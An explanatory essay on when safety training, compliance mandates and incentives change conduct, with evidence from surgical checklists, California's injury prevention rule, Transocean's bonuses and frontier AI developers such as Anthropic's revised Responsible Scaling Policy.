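People forget what they learn in security training. In several studies that Ho and colleagues reviewed, quiz scores rose after training and fell back to their old level within four or five months. In another, the gains disappeared after one month. At that rate, an annual course would leave people with no extra knowledge for more than half the year.

Courses are also often too general. Dyreborg and colleagues found that the less effective approaches tried to prevent all kinds of injury at once, for example through safety training that did not address specific hazards. A general course on AI that would probably satisfy the EU's AI literacy duty has the same weakness. An engineer who has learned that models can be dangerous still has to work out whether a strange number on the screen is a sign of danger, a software bug or nothing at all. Training at the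 moment of a mistake is more specific, but, as the phishing trial shows, it interrupts people who are trying to do something else.

Companies can make matters worse by treating the completion rate as the goal, since completion is easy to count and show to a regulator. In the phishing trial, people completed 33% of sessions with the general static page but only 16% with the general interactive lesson. A manager trying to raise completion would therefore choose the static page, even though finishing it brought no measurable benefit. Employees who had completed several static sessions were more likely to click on later emails, perhaps because only people who kept clicking had the chance to complete several.

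Managers affect whether training works through the time they allow for it. When a manager moves a deadline so that the team can take part in an exercise, the team learns that the exercise matters, because they can see that other work was put off for it. If they are told to finish the course in the evening, they learn that it is a formality. The evidence for this is indirect. Diversity training worked better where someone was responsible for results, and the ethics exam worked worse at firms where misconduct was common, which suggests that conditions at a firm can strengthen or cancel a course's effect.

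### A trial that a developer could run

Robson and colleagues reviewed trials on nurses, clerical workers, miners and farmers. Ho and colleagues studied hospital staff, and Kowaleski and colleagues studied financial advisers. None of this research covered people who train AI models. A frontier developer could test whether training changes its own engineers' conduct as the phishing trial did, by creating harmless test situations and recording what people do.

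Suppose a developer has 600 engineers in 60 teams of ten. Everyone keeps taking whatever course the law requires. The developer randomly chooses 30 teams for an extra two-hour exercise, in which engineers practise on examples from their own work, such as a safety test that seems reassuring only because the software skipped half the questions. It should assign whole teams, because engineers who did the exercise would otherwise pass on what they learned to colleagues in the comparison group.

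The developer could test the effect of managers' time in the same trial. It would randomly choose half the teams in each group and give their managers a fixed number of hours each month to follow up on odd results, with deadlines adjusted to match. Teams would then get the exercise alone, the time alone, both, or neither. If the time alone works as well as both together, the engineers probably already knew what to do and lacked only the chance.

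Over the following year, the safety team would occasionally plant faults in test results, datasets or monitoring connections, and count how many the engineers reported and how quickly. The faults must be harmless, and someone outside the teams must keep a list of them so that none affects a real launch decision. Staff should know that the checks happen, but not when. UC San Diego Health assured its employees that their results would not affect their jobs. A developer should promise the same, or engineers will concentrate on spotting the planted faults. The developer should also count false alarms, because engineers could overwhelm the safety team if they start reporting everything because of the exercise.

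Planted faults can be unrealistic, so the developer should track ordinary work too. It can use its logs to measure what share of new training runs had working monitoring from the first day, or how early teams handed over models for testing. Measuring these one month, six months and a year after engineers take the training would show how fast the effect fades. Quiz scores and completion rates are worth recording only to help explain the results.

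The size of the company limits what such a trial can detect. Ho and colleagues calculated that they needed 2,095 people in each group for a 90% chance of detecting a difference of five percentage points. The imaginary developer has only 300 in each, and each person adds less information because members of a team tend to behave alike. With teams of 10 and a modest correlation of 0.05 within teams, the effective sample size shrinks by a factor of 1 + (10 - 1) × 0.05, or 1.45, so 300 engineers count as about 207 independent ones. If untrained engineers report 40% of planted faults and each engineer meets one fault, the trial would have about an 80% chance of detecting an increase to 54%. To detect smaller gains, the developer would have to plant more faults per engineer or pool its results with other companies.

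A second trial could show whether requiring this kind of training makes a difference. The developer would require the exercise for some randomly chosen teams and make it optional for others. It would then need to compare all the engineers in both groups, including those who declined, because engineers who volunteer for a safety exercise were probably more careful to begin with.

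## When do compliance requirements make work safer, and when do they only add paperwork?

A requirement tends to make work safer when it names a specific precaution and someone checks that people take it. When the checks cover only documents, companies mostly produce documents. Similarly, a company judged on course completion can raise its completion rate without changing what its engineers do.

### How a rule comes apart from its purpose

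Symbolic compliance means meeting the letter of a requirement without changing the work itself. The idea goes back to the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan, who argued in 1977 that organisations adopt many of their departments, job titles and written procedures because outsiders expect them. These structures make an organisation look legitimate, which helps it survive whether or not they help with the work. Where they would interfere with daily tasks, the organisation keeps the two separate. This can happen without any dishonesty, as when a safety officer sincerely writes a policy that the engineers never read.

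Lauren Edelman, another sociologist, applied the idea to law. American civil rights law banned discrimination at work without specifying what employers had to do to comply. In 1992 she described how employers responded with equal-opportunity offices and written policies, which showed attention to the law even where hiring stayed the same. She and her colleagues later found that judges had come to accept these structures as evidence of fair treatment, so employers had helped decide what counted as compliance. Frontier developers have a similar opportunity when a law requires them to describe their governance practices but lets them choose what those practices are.

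Inspections do not always show whether work is safe. In *The Audit Society* (1997), the accounting scholar Michael Power argued that when auditors cannot examine all of an organisation's work, they instead examine its system for controlling that work. The organisation then puts effort into making the system easy to audit, with sign-offs, logs and minutes. An auditor can truthfully report that everything is in order without having looked at the work itself.

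Rae and Provan (2019), in *Safety work versus the safety of work*, define "safety work" as activity whose main purpose is to manage safety, such as writing risk assessments, and the "safety of work" as the actual prevention of harm. Because the safety of work is extremely hard to measure, evidence of safety work takes its place. Rae and Provan regard safety work as mainly a performance, but not a pointless one, because an organisation that did none could not convince outsiders that it was doing enough and would have to stop its main business.

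Safety specialists can also get caught up in work done for show. *An ethnography of the safety professional's dilemma* (Provan, Rae and Dekker, 2019) found that safety professionals concentrated on administrative, visible and social tasks, and often could not say what a task was meant to achieve. They had more difficulty changing the physical conditions of work. At an AI developer, a system card is safety work, while a model's resistance to misuse is part of the safety of work, so a company can publish a thorough card for a badly protected model.

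### Surgical checklists

Medicine offers an unusually good test because researchers have studied the World Health Organization (WHO) surgical checklist both as a joint project between hospitals and researchers and as a government policy. The surgical team goes through the 19 items aloud, confirming things such as the patient's identity and the steps to prevent infection.

Haynes and colleagues (2009), in *A surgical safety checklist to reduce morbidity and mortality*, introduced a checklist at eight hospitals, from Seattle to Ifakara, Tanzania. The study covered more than 7,600 patients, according to MDedge's *Reliance on Checklist Cuts Surgical Deaths*. Hospitals around the world soon adopted the checklist. From July 2010, Ontario's health ministry required hospitals to report publicly how often they used one. Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014), in *Introduction of Surgical Safety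 Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, compared three months of surgery before each hospital adopted its checklist with three months afterwards.

| | Haynes and colleagues | Urbach and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | 8 | 101 |
| Size | More than 7,600 patients | 215,711 procedures |
| Deaths, before and after | 1.5% and 0.8% | 0.71% and 0.65% |
| Relative fall in deaths | 47% | 8% |
| Complications, before and after | 11% and 7% | 3.86% and 3.82% |
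| Relative fall in complications | 36% | 1% |

Neither of the changes in Ontario was statistically significant. Easier cases don't explain the difference between Ontario's results and those of the eight hospitals. About 60% of Ontario's patients did not stay in hospital, and a fifth of the procedures were on eyes, but the patients who did stay had a death rate of 1.71% before the checklist, slightly above the rate in the eight hospitals, and it fell only to 1.58%.

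The Ontario study was large enough to detect a large benefit. It estimated that the odds of dying were 9% lower after the checklist was introduced (odds ratio 0.91, 95% confidence interval 0.80 to 1.03). That interval rules out anything like a halving of deaths but allows for a fall of up to a fifth, which would be well worth having. Even the observed drop in the death rate from 0.71% to 0.65%, if the checklist caused it, would mean about 64 fewer deaths among the 106,370 procedures in the later period. The study therefore doesn't prove that the checklist mandate did nothing, though people sometimes cite it as proof.

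The design of the original study probably exaggerated the benefit. Both teams compared hospitals only with their own past results, so neither could rule out other causes. Surgical results tend to improve over time anyway, which would make any new practice look good. Staff at the eight hospitals also knew that researchers were watching, and people often work more carefully under observation. Urbach and colleagues add that hospitals are more likely to publish good results than bad ones. In Ontario, complications fell significantly at six hospitals and rose significantly at three, so a researcher who had studied only one of the six could have published a good result.

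When Urbach and colleagues wrote their paper, no randomised trial had shown that the checklist worked. Arvid Haugen and colleagues published one in 2015, in which surgical units at two Norwegian hospitals adopted the checklist in random order. Complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5%, although the overall fall in deaths was not statistically significant. The checklist can evidently help, so its effect depends a good deal on how hospitals introduce it.

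In Ontario, more than a third of the hospitals started using a surgical checklist in April 2010, shortly before public reporting began. Nearly all of them ran some kind of educational programme, but the province required no formal team training. Hospitals then reported using the checklist in at least 98% of operations, but that figure doesn't measure whether the surgeon stopped to listen. Typically a coordinator, often a nurse in the operating theatre, decided whether the team had completed the checklist.

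At a Dutch hospital that made the checklist compulsory, staff completed it fully in only 39% of operations. The odds of death fell by 77% among patients whose teams completed every item, but did not fall among those whose teams completed only some items or none. The checklist probably didn't cause much of this difference, as Urbach and colleagues warn, because teams are more likely to skip items when a patient is already in danger. Still, with a 39% completion rate, the hospital was very unlikely to be getting the checklist's full benefit.

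Apart from the eight-hospital study, the early studies that found large benefits had combined the checklist with extensive team training or with a longer series of checks from before surgery to discharge. The most likely explanation for Ontario's result is therefore that the first study overstated what a checklist can do and that many Ontario teams adopted the form without much of the conversation it was meant to start. Nobody measured the quality of those conversations, so it is unclear how much each factor contributed.

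### Rules that make companies write their own plans

Regulators of complicated industries often can't give every company the same checklist, because companies differ too much or change their methods too quickly. They may also be unable to set a target and measure the result, if the harm is rare or hard to trace. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) describes the remaining option, which is to require each company to study its own hazards, write a plan for controlling them and, usually, carry it out.

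American meat and poultry inspectors used to examine carcasses by sight and smell, which could not reveal most microbes. Since the late 1990s, processors have had to identify the hazards at every stage of production, find the points where they can control them, set a limit for each point and keep records. Similar rules for chemical plants followed the 1984 disaster at Bhopal in India. The laws that make frontier developers publish and follow a safety framework take the same approach. It is well suited to AI because catastrophes are too rare for regulators to judge safety by counting them, and a precaution written into law this year may not work for next year's models.

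The weakness of the approach lies in the company's incentives. Coglianese and Lazer describe the company as deciding first whether to plan and then whether to act on the plan. Planning costs the company C. Acting on the plan brings a payoff M, which may be negative and which the company learns only by planning. The regulator can impose an expected penalty of P1 for failing to plan and P2 for planning but not acting. Roughly, the company will plan if E(M) − C > −P1, where E(M) is the payoff it expects before planning, and will act on the plan if M > −P2.

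Sometimes a company would gain from making its work safer, and the regulator only has to make it look for ways to do so. Massachusetts requires firms that use toxic chemicals to study how they could use less, but does not require them to act on what they find. In one survey, about 80% of facilities said they had carried out at least some of the projects they identified. Coglianese and Lazer think that more often, safety costs a company more than it gains, and the regulator has to enforce both the planning and the action.

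Forcing companies to act on what they find can discourage honest planning. Suppose a company sees a 10% chance that a study will reveal a way to save $1 million. The study is worth $100,000 on average, so the company will pay for it if it costs less than that. If there is also a 10% chance that the study will reveal a hazard that the regulator would force the company to fix for $2 million, the expected value becomes $100,000 − $200,000, a loss of $100,000 before the cost of the study itself. The company would then prefer not to know, and if it has to carry out the study anyway, it has a reason to hide what it finds or to treat the study as paperwork.

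California has applied this kind of rule to all employers since 1991. They must have an injury and illness prevention programme, which means telling workers about risks, looking for and fixing hazards, training staff and investigating injuries. *An Evaluation of the California Injury and Illness Prevention Program* (Mendeloff, Gray and colleagues, 2012), a study for the research organisation RAND Corporation, was the first to evaluate the rule.

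The results depended on what inspectors looked for. According to EHS Today's *Adequate Enforcement of Cal-OSHA’s I2P2 Can Reduce Injuries* (2012), injury rates fell by more than 20% in the two years after inspectors found that a workplace had failed to train workers, deal with hazards or investigate injuries. That is about one fewer injury a year at a workplace with 100 employees. But inspectors cited these failures in only about 5% of inspections. In another 20%, they cited employers only for having no written programme, and the average penalty was $150. Inspectors often did no more than read the written programme.

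Requiring the document seems to have achieved little. Mendeloff and colleagues found no fall in injuries after employers were cited only for lacking it. Before being cited, these employers had better safety records than employers with no violation, so a missing document was a poor sign of danger. The researchers could not link any improvement in the state's workplace death rate to the rule. First-time inspections found as many violations in 2007 as in 1993, which suggests that many employers either had never heard of the rule or did not fear the penalty.

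The evaluation's encouraging result is less certain than the headline figure implies. It came from injury rates that employers had reported to federal regulators, while a second dataset, from workers' compensation reports with large gaps, showed no effect. The workplaces with specific violations also had worse records to start with, and some might have improved anyway after a bad year. However, injuries fell even where no accident had prompted the inspection. The evidence suggests that checking workplace practices works better than checking paperwork, but it doesn't establish by how much.

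### Anthropic's thresholds

Anthropic imposed a rule of this kind on itself. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, adopted in September 2023, required particular protections once a model's abilities crossed a certain threshold, for example in helping people make biological weapons. Readers generally took the policy to mean that the company would delay training or release if those protections were not in place. On February 24, 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with a version that drops this implied promise to pause.

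Holden Karnofsky led the rewrite. He had helped METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, devise such policies in 2023, and he joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025. His essay *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026) gives his own reasons for the change and a rare first-hand account of how a mandate affected daily work at a frontier developer.

Karnofsky thinks the old policy succeeded in one area. It committed Anthropic to making its models resist "jailbreaks", which are tricks for getting round a model's restrictions, when people asked for help with chemical or biological weapons. Researchers developed new filters largely because of that commitment. Other staff then had to build the filters into Anthropic's products, keep them fast and cheap, deal with customers whose harmless requests they blocked, and make sure partner companies ran them too. Many of these staff had other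 priorities and their own views about what was dangerous, but a public goal backed by leaders gave them a common reason to help. Karnofsky believes Anthropic would not have achieved the same protection without something like the policy, although he is unsure it deserved so much effort.

Some of the paperwork helped as well. When Anthropic wrote a public report on these safeguards, staff had to gather information from across the company, which showed them where the protections were weakest. Later, when someone proposed loosening a filter, colleagues often pointed out that they would have to explain the change in the next report. Reporting is safety work in Rae and Provan's sense, and here it seems to have improved the safety of work too.

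Information security went less well. Staff concentrated on a few measures to protect model weights, especially limits on how fast data can leave the company's systems. Karnofsky worries that this drew effort away from many small, dull improvements that would have protected against a wider range of attacks. Staff also disagreed about whether the standard covered theft by the company's own skilled employees.

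The thresholds above that level caused the most serious trouble. People generally understood the policy to require protecting model weights against state-backed attackers once models became capable enough, and Anthropic's leaders thought models could well reach that point within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to build such protection in time without pausing development, perhaps for years, or doing something equally drastic. Declaring that a model had reached the threshold could therefore have been extremely damaging to the company. He describes "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities", along with pressure to judge that the safeguards were on track. He does not think this pressure led Anthropic to make any unreasonable judgments.

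This is the incentive in Coglianese and Lazer's example, with a pause in place of the $2 million repair. The incentive is especially dangerous when the evidence is unclear, because people can then give the convenient answer without feeling dishonest. The evidence was often unclear. Anthropic switched on its stronger protections in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, even after a well-funded randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high.

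Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates functions that the old thresholds had combined. One part recommends what the whole industry would have to do to keep risks low, but does not commit Anthropic to doing it alone. A "Frontier Safety Roadmap" sets goals for the company itself, which Karnofsky says his colleagues chose to be ambitious but achievable. "Risk Reports" describe the current level of danger, including from models that Anthropic uses only internally. If the company goes ahead with a high-risk system, it must explain why and compare its safeguards with its competitors'. Karnofsky expects staff to be more honest in these reports because an unwelcome conclusion no longer triggers a pause. Missing a Roadmap goal would lead to embarrassment, annoyed leaders and worse performance reviews.

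Anthropic also cited competition, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. It argued that if it slowed down alone, less careful companies could take the lead, and it would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. This argument doesn't depend on whether the old thresholds distorted anyone's judgement.

Critics reply that a promise imposes discipline only if it requires the company to give something up. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, says the abandoned commitments include one not to move ahead if doing so would be dangerous. In a LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one commenter recalled Anthropic employees saying on more than a dozen occasions that the policy bound the company. He argued that a company that can change a commitment whenever it likes has not made one. Another commenter called the change a broken promise on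 which people had based career decisions. A third pointed to the money that Anthropic's chief executive and Karnofsky, through his wife, stand to make from the company.

Karnofsky answers that the old policy had always allowed for revision, and that changing it took him a year of effort. He also doubts that the threat of a pause was what motivated people. As he saw it, staff never put the policy's goals above everything else, and most of its force came from everyone knowing that leaders had publicly backed those goals. If he is right, the Roadmap may keep much of that force. His account of the distortion is persuasive because it matches what theory predicts and because he is criticizing a policy he helped design. He is less persuasive on what will replace the threat. He concedes that the new rules do not force a company to write a good Risk Report or a demanding Roadmap, and he relies on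 committed staff and comparison between companies to keep standards up. At a company with neither, both documents could easily become symbolic.

Anthropic could have dealt with part of the problem by having an outside reviewer, who would not lose money if the answer was yes, judge whether a model had crossed a line. The new policy requires external review only once models reach a very high level of ability, although Anthropic says it wants regular reviews sooner and has begun one. Karnofsky says impartial reviewers are hard to find, partly because many Anthropic employees have friends in AI safety organisations and may become major donors to them. But a company is likely to change a rule it cannot meet, and outside review would not have made the security target reachable.

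### When a mandate helps

To make work safer, a mandate needs inspectors who check the work as well as the written policy. Suppose a rule requires developers to connect every training run to a monitoring system. An inspector can find out whether engineers comply by picking ten recent runs and asking for their logs, whereas asking for the monitoring policy would only show her that the company has one. RAND researchers similarly recommended that when inspectors in California find a hazard or an injury, they ask why the employer's programme had not prevented it.

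That takes more time and skill than reading a document, and regulators are often short of both. Coglianese and Lazer cite a 2002 government report which said that food inspectors, although present in every plant, typically lacked the expertise to judge the plans they were checking. The California State Auditor found that 32% of posts at the state's workplace safety agency were vacant in the 2023–24 fiscal year. An agency that has to judge tests for dangerous AI abilities will compete for staff with the companies it inspects.

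People also have to be able to do what the rule asks. *The Pennsylvania Certified Safety Committee Program* (2010) studied a state programme that certifies workplace safety committees, and found that injuries fell at firms that trained their committee members as required. But so many firms ignored this and other requirements that the programme had no detectable effect overall. Together with the surgical studies, this suggests that a rule should come with training and time for the people who must carry it out. Anthropic's experience also suggests that a target can draw people into unfamiliar work if they think they can reach it, but encourages excuses if they think they can't.

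Compliance requirements need to make it safe to report honest findings. A developer that must stop work whenever its own staff find a danger will be tempted not to find one, so it needs safeguards such as independent tests, open records or whistleblower rights. Without them, stricter rules may make the evidence less reliable.

Even a well-designed planning rule has limits. In *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, Coglianese and Nash conclude that such approaches can do some good but are unlikely to be reliable enough to be the mainstay of environmental protection. A regulator that can specify a precaution or measure a result directly should usually do that as well, as American food regulators do when they test meat for salmonella. Precise rules for AI can go out of date quickly, so one compromise is to keep the binding duty general and publish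 detailed guidance that the regulator can revise. Companies could depart from the guidance if they showed that their own method was as safe.

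## How do pay, promotion and launch dates affect the effort engineers put into safety?

Strong rewards for shipping products tend to draw engineers away from safety work, even when everyone at the company wants both. A regulator's guidance can describe a careful launch, but engineers still have to find time for it, and they most easily find time for work that their managers notice and reward. Economists have a precise model of this problem, and most of the evidence for it comes from sales, schools, construction and oil drilling. Outsiders learn about AI developers from small interview studies and press reports, so several steps in the argument are still inferences.

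### One engineer and two tasks

In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) asked how an employer should pay someone with several duties when it can measure only some of them. Most earlier models gave the worker one task, so pay affected only how hard he worked. When he has several, pay also affects how he divides his attention among them.

In the model, a worker decides how many hours to give each of two tasks. The company benefits from both but sees only an imperfect measure of the results. It pays a fixed wage and can add a bonus that rises in proportion to the measure. The worker weighs the pay against the strain of the work and dislikes having an uncertain income. Holmstrom and Milgrom also assume that people don't mind working up to a certain point. Someone on a fixed wage will therefore work up to that point and divide the time as the company asks.

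Suppose an engineer ships features and also checks them for safety. Her manager can count the features but can't tell how carefully she checked them. She doesn't mind working eight hours a day, but working a longer day of T hours is as bad for her as losing (T − 8)²/2 in pay. If her pay is flat, she has no reason to work more than eight hours or to prefer either task, so if her manager asks for six hours of shipping and two of safety, she does that.

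Now the company adds a bonus of 1 for every hour of shipping. If she spends s hours on shipping and q on safety, she gains s − (s + q − 8)²/2 on top of her salary. Past the eighth hour, each further hour adds about T − 8 to her strain, where T = s + q, so she keeps working until that equals the bonus, at T = 9. An hour of safety work is as tiring as an hour of shipping but earns no bonus, so she spends all nine hours on shipping. She gains 9 − 0.5 = 8.5, compared with 7 − 0.5 = 6.5 if she had kept two of the nine hours for safety.

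Any bonus for shipping, however small, ends the safety work. With a bonus of b, the engineer works 8 + b hours and spends them all on shipping. Even a bonus of 0.01 has this effect, although it adds less than a minute of work. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove a general version of this result. If the job is worthless to the employer without the unmeasured task, and hours on the two tasks are interchangeable, the best bonus for the measured task is zero.

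They also consider tasks that compete less directly. The best bonus for shipping then depends on B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂/C₂₂), where B₁ and B₂ are what an extra hour of shipping and an extra hour of safety are worth to the company, and C₁₂/C₂₂ is the number of safety hours that each extra hour of shipping displaces. When hours are interchangeable, the ratio is 1, which leaves B₁ − B₂. If the company has divided the day well, an extra hour is worth the same on either task, so the best bonus is zero. The ratio can also be negative, for instance if building automated tests for a feature makes the safety checks easier, in which case a bonus for shipping helps safety too.

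The company could instead pay the same bonus for both tasks. The engineer would then work nine hours and be willing to spend two of them on safety. But the company would have to measure safety, and a poor measure would make her pay depend partly on luck. In the model, a worker with risk aversion r needs ½rα²σ² in extra expected pay to make up for the risk of a bonus of α on a measure with variance σ². Suppose r is 1, the bonus is 1 and the measure is typically wrong by two hours, so that σ² is 4. The company would have to raise her expected pay by 2.5 to get one more hour of work out of her, with 2 making up for the risk and 0.5 for the longer day.

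### Pride, separate jobs and promotion

The fall to zero assumes that the engineer cares only about pay and tiredness. Suppose she also takes pride in careful work, so that safety work is worth 2 an hour to her at the start of the day and steadily less until it is worth nothing after two hours. On flat pay, she does two hours of it. With the shipping bonus of 1 an hour, she stops after one hour, when more safety work becomes worth less to her than the bonus. Half of the safety work remains because of her pride, but a bonus of 2 an hour would eliminate all of it.

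| Arrangement | Hours on shipping | Hours on safety |
|---|---|---|
| Flat pay | 6 | 2 |
| Bonus of 1 for shipping | 9 | 0 |
| Bonus of 1 for either task, with two hours of safety requested | 7 | 2 |
| Bonus of 1 for shipping, engineer takes pride in safety | 8 | 1 |

Another remedy is to separate the jobs. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that a company should give the tasks that are hardest to measure to one person, with weak incentives, and the tasks that are easiest to measure to another, with strong incentives. Suppose four engineers on flat pay each spend six hours a day on shipping and two on safety, for a total of 24 hours of shipping and eight of safety. If three of them instead work only on shipping, and a bonus leads each to work nine hours, while the fourth spends eight hours on safety for a flat salary, the company gets 27 hours of shipping and the same eight of safety.

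This is a good argument for dedicated safety staff, but it applies only where the tasks can be separated. At a frontier developer, safety specialists depend on other engineers to hand over models early enough to test and to tell them about odd results. The three engineers on a bonus would have no reason to spend time on either task.

Most employees earn a fixed salary, as Holmström (2016) points out in his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, but they also work to impress whoever decides on promotions. This can distort their effort in much the same way as a bonus, because visible work counts for more. If an AI company promotes people for launches, its engineers effectively have a shipping bonus even if their contracts don't include one. A company can weaken this effect by basing raises and promotions partly on seniority. It can also change what managers track, since a new performance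 indicator can have a surprisingly strong effect even with little money attached.

The model's predictions about how firms pay people are better supported than its predictions about how workers divide their time. Research on American electronics firms found that they tended to use their own salaried sales staff where individual sales were hard to measure or where work other than selling mattered, and to use independent agents on commission elsewhere. The model predicts this pattern, but the pattern isn't direct evidence that anyone neglected a task.

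Holmström relies on scandals as evidence of what strong rewards do to a measure. Branch managers at Wells Fargo, a bank that measured their sales daily, opened accounts without customers' knowledge. In Atlanta, where test scores had become a basis for rewards, investigators found that 44 of 56 schools had cheated on a 2009 test. Strong rewards can evidently corrupt a measure, but these examples were picked because something went badly wrong, so they don't show how often that happens.

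### Paying for safety

If rewards for shipping crowd out safety, companies could reward safety as well. Companies in dangerous industries have often done this by paying bonuses for low numbers of reported injuries, which workers can achieve by having fewer accidents or by reporting fewer of them. *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012), a review by the US Government Accountability Office for Congress, says that BP tied workers' bonuses at its Texas City refinery to low injury rates before the fatal explosion there in 2005. An independent panel later found that workers at the refinery had feared reprisals for reporting risky conditions.

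The US Government Accountability Office distinguishes "rate-based" safety incentive schemes, which reward low injury rates, from "behaviour-based" ones, which reward actions such as suggesting a safety improvement. It estimated that in 2010, 22% of American manufacturers had a rate-based scheme and 14% had a behaviour-based one.

There is little evidence that rate-based bonuses suppress reporting. GAO found only two studies that had tested whether safety incentives affect reporting, and neither found an effect. Only one examined rate-based rewards, and it relied on nurses' impressions of how often people at their workplaces reported injuries. Several experts GAO interviewed still thought that these schemes discourage reporting, particularly of minor injuries that are easy to hide. They expected the problem to be worse when a whole team loses its reward because one member got hurt. The case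 study *Under-reporting of work-related disorders in the workplace* supports their view. In the workplace it examined, safety incentives appeared to reduce proper reporting, and managers wanted to reach a goal of no reported injuries.

Punishing injured workers may discourage injury reporting more than rewarding workers for avoiding injury does. Lipscomb, Nolan and colleagues (2013), in *Safety, Incentives, and the Reporting of Work-Related Injuries Among Union Carpenters*, surveyed 1,020 apprentices in the American Midwest. Fewer than half said that people on their current site reported injuries always or most of the time. That answer was 23% more common on sites that rewarded individuals for avoiding injury, contrary to what critics of such rewards would predict, and about half as common on sites that disciplined injured workers.

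The survey recorded apprentices' perceptions at one point in time, and only about 70 of them worked under that kind of discipline. The sites with rewards also tended to coach workers on safety, which may explain why reporting was better there. So the survey doesn't show that rate-based bonuses are harmless, but it gives a company a strong reason to stop punishing people for bad news before it worries about rewards.

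At an AI developer, a bonus for a quarter without incidents would encourage a team to label a worrying event as an ordinary software bug. Rewarding useful behaviour seems safer. In one study that GAO reviewed, injuries fell when rewards were based on behaviour but not when they were based on injury rates. The design of the reward still matters. *Exploring Opportunities in Usable Hazard Analysis Processes for AI Engineering* (Martelaro, Smith and Zilovic, 2022) includes an account of a company that paid employees a bonus if a potential failure they had reported later occurred. Under that rule, an employee whose warning led to a repair that prevented the failure would get nothing.

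### Transocean's safety bonuses

Deepwater Horizon, a Transocean drilling rig working for BP, exploded in the Gulf of Mexico on April 20, 2010, killing eleven people. Holmström treats BP's part in the disaster as a multitask problem. BP had encouraged its exploration arm to be more aggressive, and success in exploration is easy to measure. A slight delay in repairing a backup system may seem to carry hardly any risk, so people under pressure are tempted to accept it. He judges that the push for exploration was probably one of several causes, but he did not measure its effect.

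The following spring, Transocean gave its most senior managers two thirds of their maximum safety bonus (Claims Journal, *Transocean Executives Get Safety Bonuses Despite Gulf Oil Spill Deaths*, 2011). The company told shareholders that 2010 had been the best year for safety in its history, "notwithstanding the tragic loss of life". It based this on its rate of recordable incidents and a measure of how severe incidents could have been. In *Bonuses come first at Transocean*, Barr (2011) objected that these statistics left out the 11 deaths.

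The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates listed companies, told Transocean to explain how it calculated the two figures and how they compared with earlier years. In November 2011 the company expanded its account of executive pay in its *Form 10-K/A* (2011). Safety was only one of the goals that determined its annual cash bonuses, which came to 44.8% of target overall.

In 2009, the year before, Transocean had also reported its lowest incident rate yet, 0.77 per 200,000 hours worked, although four employees died on its rigs that year. That time it withheld all executive bonuses, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in *Gulf Spill Rig Owner*, a blog post by the National Wildlife Federation, a campaign group. Transocean had therefore set aside its main safety statistic when deciding on bonuses even before Deepwater Horizon exploded.

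Injury rates like these mostly reflect common accidents, such as slips and falls. A company can get better at preventing those while its defences against a blowout get worse. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates chemical accidents, found in *At the Time of 2010 Gulf Blowout, Transocean, BP, Industry Associations* (2012) that companies and regulators across the offshore industry had judged safety largely by personal injuries, which overshadowed signs of a possible catastrophe. A later report (U.S. Chemical Safety Board, 2016) concluded that Transocean's bonuses focused too little on "process safety", meaning the prevention of fires, explosions and major leaks. BP's individual performance plans had no measures of process safety.

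This shows that a large company can pay bonuses for safety and meet its targets while leaving its worst risk out of the calculation, though it doesn't prove that the bonuses helped cause the explosion. AI developers could easily leave out their worst risks too, because counting blocked requests or passed tests is much easier than estimating the chance of a catastrophe.

### What staff at technology companies have described

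Three interview studies published between 2021 and 2023 describe technology companies from the inside. They mostly concern ethics, fairness and ordinary product failures, and they predate the frontier safety frameworks, so they are best read as history.

Bogdana Rakova and colleagues interviewed 26 people at 19 organisations for a 2021 study of "responsible AI", the effort to make AI products fair and accountable. They found that incentives often worked against this effort and that companies tended to act only under outside pressure. In 2023 Sanna Ali and colleagues reported that workers responsible for AI ethics struggled to get attention for it in technology companies organised around product launches. These companies based goals and rewards on metrics, and ethics was hard to quantify. Frequent reorganisations broke up the relationships these workers relied on, and those who raised problems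 took a personal risk.

Martelaro and colleagues studied hazard analysis, in which a team works out in advance how a system could fail. They approached 37 people and interviewed eight, including the safety lead at a self-driving car company. Formal hazard analysis was common mainly in regulated industries. Elsewhere, teams often skipped it because they thought it took too long, and competition added to the time pressure. One participant tried to introduce a new method at a company that appreciated the thinking behind it but couldn't fit it into the team's schedule. Fear of blame had also discouraged organisations from looking for hazards, because a company is easier to hold responsible for a danger it knows about.

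The studies' agreement with one another and with the multitask model is only modest evidence, because people who struggle to get attention for their work are especially likely to notice bad incentives, and none of the studies measured how engineers spent their hours. The low response to Martelaro's group may also be informative. The group suspected the subject was sensitive because knowledge of risks can create legal liability, and two participants asked to see the questions first to make sure they had approval to answer.

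More recent accounts come from former employees and journalists. David Robinson complained that OpenAI sprints between launches. In *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, Nolan (2026) reports that three former Anthropic employees and two other people familiar with the company said it had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew to more than 5,000 employees. Anthropic replied that it remains true to its vision of putting safety and people at the centre. Growth alone could cause this strain, because early recruits came mostly from the AI safety community and a company of that size has to hire more widely.

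### The computing power promised to Superalignment

Engineers' hours are only partly interchangeable, since few people are equally good at shipping features and finding hidden faults. Computing power fits the model's assumption much better, because a chip running a safety experiment can't train a new product at the same time.

In July 2023 OpenAI set up its Superalignment team to work out how people could control AI systems far more capable than themselves. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years. According to a New Yorker investigation summarised by Tech Brew, the team got about 1–2%, on the oldest hardware. OpenAI later dissolved the team. Jan Leike, who co-led it, wrote when he resigned in May 2024 that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power.

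The two percentages may not be shares of the same total. If OpenAI's computing power had tripled since the promise, for example, 2% of the new total would equal 6% of the old one. OpenAI had also set no yearly minimum, so it could have planned to provide most of the power later. Even so, the reported amount was far below a fifth.

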